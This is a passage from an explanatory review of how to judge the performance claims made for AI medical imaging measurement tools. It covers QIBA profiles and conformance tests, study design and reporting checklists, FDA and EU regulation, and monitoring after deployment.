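An imperfect measurement can also be better than none. *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment* describes a Chinese trial in which 3,825 patients had treatment guided either by QFR or by a doctor's visual judgement of the X-ray images. Event rates after one year were 5.8% with QFR and 8.8% with visual judgement. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* points out that the Chinese and European trials used QFR software from different companies, so the products may perform differently. Even if they perform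 the same, the trials' results are compatible, because QFR could be better than visual judgement and worse than a pressure wire.

How accurate an algorithm needs to be therefore depends on what it replaces and where its cut-off comes from. QFR uses the 0.80 cut-off established for the wire, so any bias relative to the wire changes who gets treated. If researchers derive the cut-off from the outcomes of patients measured with the algorithm, a constant bias does no harm, but random error still puts patients on the wrong side of the cut-off.

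## Guidance for judging the performance claimed for an AI diagnostic tool

Much of the published guidance on AI diagnostic tools aims to replace vague performance claims with ones that a study can test. For example, if a company claims that an algorithm "measures ejection fraction as accurately as a cardiologist", no study could prove this wrong, because the company hasn't specified the patients, the cardiologist, or how close the two measurements have to be.

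### What a testable claim contains

In their framework EQUIP-RPT, Li and colleagues recommend that a claim specify the task, the population, how the images were made, how the measurement was extracted from them, and the measure of performance. Where relevant, it should also name the comparator and the conditions under which the claim holds. A margin and a statement of uncertainty are needed too. For algorithm A, the company could write:

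| Element | Claim for algorithm A |
|---|---|
| Patients | Consecutive adults referred for a routine heart ultrasound at three hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Images | The two standard views, from a listed set of scanner models |
| Software and quantity | Version 2.0, with 4 points subtracted from each reading, measuring ejection fraction from one examination |
| Reference | The average of independent readings by four cardiologists who did not help to train the algorithm |
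| Measure and margin | Within 5 points of the reference in at least 85% of patients, counting a missing measurement as a failure |
| Uncertainty | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above 85% |

If each cardiologist has a random error of 3.6 points, as in the earlier example, the corrected A should come within 5 points of their average in 94% of the patients it measures. The uncorrected A would do so in 64% and B in 75%, so the claim distinguishes the three. If the corrected A fails to measure 3% of patients, its share falls to 91% of all patients. In a study of 300 patients, the confidence interval would run from about 87% to 94%, and A would pass.

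This claim covers a single measurement. To say that A can follow a patient over time, the company would need a second claim, such as "two readings of an unchanged patient differ by less than 6 points 95% of the time", and a study with repeat scans to support it.

Li and colleagues illustrate their framework with a claim that one SPECT system has a lower root mean squared error than another in a virtual trial. They specify the task and conditions but not how much lower the error must be, so a negligible difference would satisfy the claim. They do suggest confidence intervals for the underlying study.

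Naming the exact quantity matters because one product may measure some things much better than others. Qin and colleagues describe a deep learning system whose plaque measurements agreed closely with an expert's (ICC 0.964) and took 6 seconds instead of 26 minutes. They also report that AI and readers agreed poorly on whether plaque was calcified, scoring between 0.23 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A claim that AI "measures plaque accurately" could be based on the first result while a doctor relies on the AI to tell whether plaque is calcified.

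### Claims about one measurement and about change

QIBA's profiles pair a claim with the procedure needed to achieve it. Sullivan, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Concept, status summary, and outlook*, reproduce the claims for small solid lung nodules found in screening. The claim about a single measurement gives a 95% confidence interval for the true volume:

measured volume ± 1.96 × measured volume × coefficient of variation

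The claim about change gives the smallest growth that counts as real, which is 2.77 times the coefficient of variation.

| Nodule diameter | Coefficient of variation | Interval for the true volume | Growth needed to count as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 29% | 113 ± 64 mm³ | 80% |
| 8 mm | 19% | 268 ± 100 mm³ | 53% |
| 10 mm | 14% | 524 ± 144 mm³ | 39% |

A nodule that measures 6 mm could therefore have the volume of a sphere anywhere from 4.5 to 7.0 mm across. It would have to grow to about 7.3 mm before a doctor could be confident that it had grown. The comparison of three commercial nodule tools used a 25% growth threshold, which is far below what this profile supports for such small nodules.

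The 80% figure may be too low. With errors this large, the simple formula and the logarithmic one give different answers. If the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, about 7% of unchanged 6 mm nodules would appear to grow by more than 80%, instead of the intended 2.5%.

Some profile claims are too loose to be useful tests. The profile for plaque in the arteries, the subject of a *Special Report on the Consensus QIBA Profile* (2024), covers plaque burden, a ratio that ranges from 0.4 to 1.0 in the profile. The table that Sullivan and colleagues reproduce allows a standard deviation between readers of up to 0.5. Readers who picked numbers between 0.4 and 1.0 at random would meet that limit, so the figure may be a misprint. The table also sets limits for areas and wall thickness but none for total plaque volume, which most of the proposed treatment thresholds use.

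### Testing conformance with a profile

QIBA's *CT Tumor Volume Change for Advanced Disease (CTV-AD)* (2022) is an example of a full profile. It states that there is 95% confidence that a lung tumour has truly changed if its measured volume changes by more than 39% for tumours 10 to 34 mm across, 29% for those of 35 to 49 mm, and 24% for those of 50 to 100 mm. The QIBA committee estimates that if a hospital does not follow the profile and uses different radiologists and software for the two scans, the smallest detectable change for tumours of 10 to 34 mm could be about 136%.

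To support the claim, the scanner, software, physicist, technologist and radiologist must each meet a checklist of requirements. Some are simple settings, such as an image thickness between 0.5 and 2.5 mm. Another addresses the disagreement between programs by requiring the radiologist to remeasure the first scan with the current program if a different program or radiologist measured it originally.

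The software has to pass numerical tests as well. The repeatability test uses the pairs of scans taken 15 minutes apart that also served for the comparison of 12 algorithms. Of the 31 tumours, 20 meet the profile's conditions and count towards the result. For each one, the tester subtracts the logarithm of the first volume from the logarithm of the second. Then

within-subject coefficient of variation = √(sum of squared differences ÷ (2 × number of tumours))

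Suppose a program's squared differences add up to 0.08. Dividing by 40 and taking the square root gives 0.045, and multiplying by 2.77 gives a repeatability coefficient of 0.124, or about 12%. The program passes because this is below the limit of 0.16.

The profile's instructions appear to leave out the 2 in the formula. Without it, the same program would have a coefficient of 0.175 and fail. The 2 is in the standard definition and in *Statistical Issues in Testing Conformance with the Quantitative Imaging Biomarker Alliance (QIBA)* (2016), which explains the method behind these tests. A published result should therefore state which formula the tester used.

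The 0.16 limit allows for the small number of tumours. *Statistical Issues in Testing Conformance with the Quantitative Imaging Biomarker Alliance (QIBA)* sets out the test:

test statistic = number of cases × (estimated coefficient ÷ required coefficient)²

A program conforms if this statistic is below the 5th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per case. For 20 cases, that percentile is 10.9. A score of exactly 0.16 therefore gives 95% confidence that a program's true coefficient is below about 0.22. For the example program, the corresponding limit is about 0.17.

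A program that meets the requirement can still fail a small test. In the same paper's sample-size table, a program needs 29 cases if its true coefficient is 71% of the requirement, and 256 if it is 89%. The tumour profile also requires a separate test of the six largest tumours, with a limit of 0.21. Six tumours provide little evidence, since a program that scores just under 0.21 could have a true coefficient as high as 0.40.

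Next comes bias, measured on 39 phantom images of seven artificial tumours. The profile limits the total error, so a program with more random error may have less bias:

| Repeatability coefficient | Largest bias allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.6% |
| 0.10 | 4.9% |
| 0.12 | 3.6% |
| 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 0.15 | 0% |

The tester compares the allowed bias with the end of the 95% confidence interval farther from zero. If the example program's average error is +1% and the interval runs from −0.3% to 2.3%, the tester uses 2.3% and the program passes. With an average error of +3% and an interval of the same width, it would fail. If the tester treats the 39 measurements as independent, the interval will probably be too narrow, because repeated measurements of one artificial tumour tend to share an error.

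The table also shows that the 0.16 limit is misleading. A program with a coefficient of 0.15 passes the repeatability test but cannot pass the other test, because the size of its bias would have to be less than zero. A program needs a coefficient of about 0.14 or lower to have any chance of passing both.

A program that passes has met only part of what the claim requires. The profile states that its repeatability test doesn't cover changes of scanner or site. A program exactly at the 0.16 limit would account for about a sixth of the variance that the 39% claim allows, leaving the remainder for other sources of variation. This doesn't show whether hospitals stay within that remainder. The profile describes its claims as a hypothesis that studies following all its requirements have not yet fully confirmed.

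The test images are also public, so a developer may have trained on them. The profile requires the tester to report this but doesn't disqualify the program, because few other suitable images exist.

Similarly, a scanner that passes a conformance test on a phantom may be less accurate in patients. In *Conformance of a 3T radiotherapy MRI scanner to the QIBA Diffusion Profile*, one scanner met the requirements for measuring how freely water moves in tissue. Its bias was 0.05%, and its results varied by 0.9% over a year. But it was measuring purified water, and the investigators note that only repeat scans of patients could test the profile's claims about particular organs. *Quantifying multi‐institutional ADC measurement variability of 1.5 T MR‐Linacs* compared three Australian machines that combine an MRI scanner with radiotherapy. Measurements varied between machines by an average of 0.1%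 in the phantom's central vial of water and 1.1% across all its vials, but by up to 5.9% in individual vials.

### What became of QIBA

Profiles move through numbered stages as evidence builds up. QIBA's *Guidance for Profile Authors Drafting Statistical Assumption and Composite Performance Assessment Procedures* calls stage 4 "Claim Confirmed" and stage 5 "Clinically Confirmed". In December 2023, Sullivan and colleagues listed eight profiles at stage 3, eight at stage 2 and one at stage 1. After 16 years of work, none had reached stage 4. Hospitals had found the stage 3 profiles practical to follow, but nobody had confirmed in the field that following them delivers the claimed performance.

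That month, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) handed QIBA's work to a smaller Quantitative Imaging Committee. RSNA (2023) planned for the committee to oversee one to three biomarkers, endorse profiles written by others, and promote their use. RSNA also announced that it would stop maintaining the data warehouse where testers following the tumour profile are meant to download the test images. The original repeat scans are available from The Cancer Imaging Archive, but a tester also needs the spreadsheets that identify the tumours and calculate the results.

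Former QIBA members have continued the work in the independent Quantitative Medical Imaging Coalition (QMIC). Carey, in *Advancing precision medicine through quantitative imaging*, reports that QMIC started in November 2025 and has more than 300 volunteers in 15 biomarker committees. It plans to extend the profiles into guidelines for the whole imaging chain, simplify conformance testing, and persuade manufacturers to build the required settings into their scanners. Its leaders acknowledge that manufacturers regard some of those settings as trade secrets.

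In November 2026, QMIC signed an agreement with the Society of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging to develop shared guidelines for PET and SPECT (Imaging Technology News' *SNMMI, QMIC Team Up to Advance Quantitative PET, SPECT Imaging* (2026)). An organisation therefore still supports the profiles. Until QMIC confirms the profiles' claims, though, a company that advertises conformance with one has shown only that its product passed certain tests, not that hospitals get the claimed performance.

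### Guidance on conducting a study

*Methodologic Guide for Evaluating Clinical Performance and Effect of Artificial Intelligence Technology for Medical Diagnosis and Prediction* (Park and Han, 2018) is an early guide to the subject. At the time, many developers tested their programs on images held back from the training set. Park and Han argued for testing on a well-defined clinical group of patients recruited from other hospitals, and for eventually studying how the programs affect patients' outcomes. Later documents add detail to this advice, but little of it is out of date.

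The choice of patients can make an algorithm look almost perfect. Suppose an investigator tests whether algorithm B can identify ejection fractions below 40, using only people with severe heart failure (true value 25) and healthy volunteers (true value 60). B's random error of 4 points almost never moves a reading across the cut-off, so its sensitivity and specificity are both above 99.9%. With the same cut-off, they were 81% and 94% in the ordinary group of 1,000 patients described earlier, because that group included patients with true values near 40.

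Test images must also come from different patients than the training images. If a developer divides a collection by video clip instead of by patient, clips of the same heart can end up in both sets, and the program can score well partly by recognising hearts from the training set. An independent set from the same hospital avoids this, but only external testing, on images from other hospitals, can show how well the program works with other scanners, staff and patients.

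Before the test, the investigator should fix the cut-off and any correction, such as the 4 points subtracted from A, using data from other patients.

In prospective testing, the investigator plans the study and then enrols patients as they arrive. This shows how the software performs on poor images and with busy staff. QFR measurements, for example, were about half as consistent in the FAVOR III Europe trial as in the closely supervised study that preceded it, a difference that testing on good-quality stored images would not have revealed.

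The RELAINCE guidelines (Jha and colleagues, 2022), written for a task force of the same nuclear medicine society, divide evaluation into four classes. The first shows that an algorithm is promising, the second measures its technical performance on a clinical task, the third tests its effect on clinical decisions, and the fourth follows it after deployment. Each class supports a different kind of claim, so a company that has completed only the second can claim that its program measures tumours accurately but not that it improves treatment.

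In EQUIP-RPT, Li and colleagues apply similar thinking to treatment with radioactive drugs. They cover fewer uses than RELAINCE but give more detail on how to design a study of measurement. They stress the need to test the whole process, because a good result for one step may not carry through to the final number. In one challenge they describe, centres estimated the radiation dose that a patient's liver had received. The spread between centres, measured as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum, was as high as 73%, which means the upper quartile was more than six times the lower. The spread shrank substantially when the organisers removed some of the variation from earlier steps.

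Li and colleagues also recommend testing how well a method tolerates plausible departures from the protocol, such as a shorter scan. They leave the pass mark for each measure to the investigator.

The European Society of Radiology's *ESR Statement on the Validation of Imaging Biomarkers* (Alberich-Bayarri, Sourbron and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the coefficient of variation and the error relative to the true value should each be below 15%, or 20% for values near the lowest that a method can measure. The approach comes from European guidelines for laboratory tests. A fixed limit is easy to apply, but it is not based on the decision that the measurement supports. A's bias of 4 points and B's random error of 4 points are both 8% of a true ejection fraction of 50, so both algorithms pass, but at 25 each error is 16% and both fail. For tumour volume, a coefficient of variation of 15% means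 that an apparent growth of 40% could be measurement error.

When no true value is available, Alberich-Bayarri and colleagues allow sensitivity and specificity to be used instead of accuracy. They acknowledge that this tests whether the biomarker is clinically useful, not whether the measurement is correct. This distinction matters when a hospital changes software.

### Guidance on reporting and on rating studies

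A reporting guideline lists what investigators should disclose in an article, but doesn't set a standard for how good the study or the software has to be. STARD-AI (Sounderajah and colleagues, 2025), which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, adds 18 new or modified items to an earlier checklist for diagnostic tests, including items on where the data came from, how the AI was evaluated, and whether its performance differs between groups of people.

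CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, covers a wider range of studies, including those of programs that outline or measure structures without making a diagnosis. It also covers how developers built and trained the model. In their 2024 update, which has 44 items, Tejani and colleagues recommend "reference standard" in place of "ground truth", because the reference may be wrong, and "testing" in place of "validation", because developers also use "validation" for a step in training. An investigator comparing two programs' measurements of tumour volume would get more from CLAIM, while one testing whether a program detects cancer would start with STARD-AI. With either checklist, the investigator would still need a statistical plan for the comparison.

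Rating tools are for people who review published studies. Reviewers use QUADAS-2, the usual tool for studies of diagnostic accuracy, to judge whether the choice of patients, the test, the reference standard, or the flow and timing of the study could have biased the result. PROBAST+AI (Moons and colleagues, 2025) is a similar tool for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, with separate questions about developing and evaluating a model.

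Risk-of-bias tools such as QUADAS-2 may need changes before they suit studies of measurements. In their review of 108 studies of AI ejection fraction, Dembi and colleagues removed a QUADAS-2 question about diagnostic thresholds, because a continuous measurement has none, and instead asked whether any patient's data had been used both to develop and to test the model. They also judged each reference measurement by how rigorously the investigators had made it, regardless of the type of scan. Other reviewers might adapt the tool differently and reach different ratings for the same studies, so readers need to know which questions were asked to interpret a rating of "low risk of bias".

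### What regulators ask for

The FDA released its guidance *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* on 16 June 2022, according to QIBA. It covers devices that produce measurements from medical images. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe how the device produces each measurement, assess its technical performance, and give users enough information, including the measurement's uncertainty, to interpret the result. QIBA's profiles take a similar approach, but each profile sets numerical limits for one biomarker, while the FDA leaves manufacturers to propose and justify their own. Like other FDA guidance, the document is not legally binding.

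For a hospital, the most useful part is the information for users. Reporting A's reading as "54, with 95% of repeat readings of an unchanged patient within 5.5 points" is much more helpful than reporting only "54". The tumour profile similarly encourages software to display a confidence interval for the change in volume. It does not require this because it was unclear whether the FDA would treat the display as a claim that needed detailed evidence.

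Software changes more often than most medical devices, and an update can change its measurements. US law lets a manufacturer get certain future changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that such a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer doesn't need to make a new submission for an update that stays within the plan.

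A plan for algorithm A might permit retraining on images from new scanners as long as the average reading on a fixed set of scans stays within 1 point of the original version's, so that small changes can't add up. Even with such a plan, a 1-point change may be acceptable to the regulator but still push some patients under follow-up across a treatment threshold, so hospitals need to know when the software has changed.

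The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires an independent body to assess most diagnostic software before sale. Under official guidance on the regulation, manufacturers should provide evidence that the software's output is linked to the patient's condition, that the software processes its input correctly, and that it performs well in the intended patients. QIBA's conformance tests would be relevant mainly to the second of these points.

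The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also requires manufacturers of medical AI that needs such an assessment to state the system's accuracy, and the measures used to express it, in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't prescribe a measure, so a manufacturer could presumably choose a correlation coefficient and leave out the limits of agreement. Under the original timetable, this requirement applies to medical devices from August 2027. The European Commission proposed postponing it in November 2025, so manufacturers and hospitals should check which date is in force.

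Permission to sell a product in either system doesn't establish that its measurements can replace another product's, because a manufacturer can meet the requirements without running a rival's software on the same patients.

### Monitoring after deployment

A program's performance can change after a hospital buys it, because the software, scanners, staff or patients change. In December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI, with ten pilot sites to start in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will assess whether a facility tests software locally before use, trains its staff, keeps an inventory of its AI products, and monitors their performance. It covers products that the FDA regulates and some AI that it doesn't. Because the accreditation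 applies to the facility, it will show that a hospital has a system for catching problems, but it won't show that a particular program measures accurately.

The easiest way to monitor the tool is to track its average reading. The standard deviation of A's readings is about 10 points, mostly because patients really do differ. If a hospital measures 400 patients a month and an update adds 2 points to every reading, the monthly average will rise by nearly three times the standard error of the difference between two months. The hospital would probably notice, but it would see the same rise if a new clinic started referring healthier patients.

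Running the old and new versions on the same stored scans removes this ambiguity. If the differences between the two versions' readings have a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 scans give the average difference with a standard error of 0.2 points, so even a shift of 1 point would be obvious. But this comparison can't detect a problem caused by a new scanner or a change in how staff take the images.

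To detect a shift in A's readings, a cardiologist has to measure a sample of current patients without seeing those readings. If the cardiologist's random error is 3.6 points, the average difference between A and the cardiologist over 50 patients has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 2 points. The same cardiologist should measure the patients each time, or the same group should do so and average their readings, because a change of reader could also shift the average difference. A hospital can also check the scanner by regularly scanning a phantom. The team that tested its MRI scanner on purified water recommends doing this every year.

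Hospitals should also track missing measurements. If the share of patients without a measurement rises from 4% to 8% in a month with 400 patients, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. It can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the average reading, because the program may be rejecting the patients it would have measured badly.

### How far studies and products meet the guidance

External testing has become more common since Park and Han's guide. Kim and colleagues (2019) found that only 6% of 516 studies published in 2018 on AI for diagnosis from medical images had tested the program on external data. In Dembi and colleagues' review, 58 of 108 studies (54%) reported some external result. The two reviews cover different tasks, and 29 of the studies in the newer one tested commercial products, which developers had usually trained elsewhere. These differences probably exaggerate the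 improvement, but the gap is too large for them to explain all of it.

Eleven of the 108 studies had no separate test set. Their main result came from cross-validation, in which the investigators repeatedly divided one dataset into training and test parts. Sixty-six studies reported their main results per patient, 17 per examination and 25 per video clip. Confidence intervals are too narrow if they are calculated as though several clips from one patient were independent.

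Test sets may also include few patients with a low ejection fraction. They contained a median of 500 patients, examinations or clips. In the 48 studies that gave the average ejection fraction, the median of those averages was 55%, which is normal. If the standard deviation in such a study is 10 points, only about 6% of patients are below 40%, or roughly 30 out of 500. Limits of agreement from the whole group are then a poor guide to accuracy in the patients whose treatment the measurement would change.

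Evidence on commercial products has also grown. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found in 2021 that 36 of 100 radiology AI products on the European market had any peer-reviewed evidence of their performance. In a 2025 update, Antonissen and colleagues found such evidence for 66% of 173 products. The count treats a small study by the manufacturer the same as a large independent one, so 66% is an upper limit on the share with good evidence.

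A product can spread widely before the later kinds of evidence exist, as coronary plaque software has. Qin and colleagues found many studies in which plaque volume measured by AI predicted heart attacks and similar events. In one, which followed 23,314 adults from the general population, adding plaque volume to a standard risk score and a simple count of affected artery segments raised the C-statistic (another name for the C-index) only from 0.783 to 0.798. Qin and colleagues found no randomised trial of AI plaque analysis that had reported clinical outcomes, and only one, TRANSFORM, under way. In RELAINCE's terms, the evidence supports claims about measurement and prediction, but not yet a claim that using the software improves patients' health.

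### Whether checklists make studies more valid

Critics object that checklists improve the description of a study more than the study itself. An investigator could complete every item of the CLAIM checklist for a test on 20 patients from one hospital, with a reference drawn by the same cardiologist who trained the algorithm. The article would be transparent, but its evidence would still be poor, and the completed checklist might make the study look more trustworthy than it is.

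The objection is correct about what a checklist can do alone, but reporting is more useful than it implies. Readers can correct the repeatability coefficient in the study of AI plaque measurements on repeat scans only because the investigators also published their limits of agreement. Dembi and colleagues planned to count how many algorithms overestimated and how many underestimated, but could not because the studies did not consistently report the direction of the bias, which takes only a few words to state.

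Good reporting can't make up for data that a study never collected. If nobody scanned the patients twice, the repeatability coefficient can't be estimated, however well the methods are described. Guidance on conducting a study can prevent this if investigators read it before they begin, but many authors first see a reporting checklist when a journal asks for one at submission.

A conformance test improves on both kinds of guidance because a program that measures badly can fail it. However, developers can tune their programs to the test images if these are public. Keeping the images secret would prevent this, but an organisation would have to pay to collect them, secure them and replace them as scanners change. RSNA decided to stop maintaining QIBA's data warehouse, which suggests that such funding is hard to sustain.
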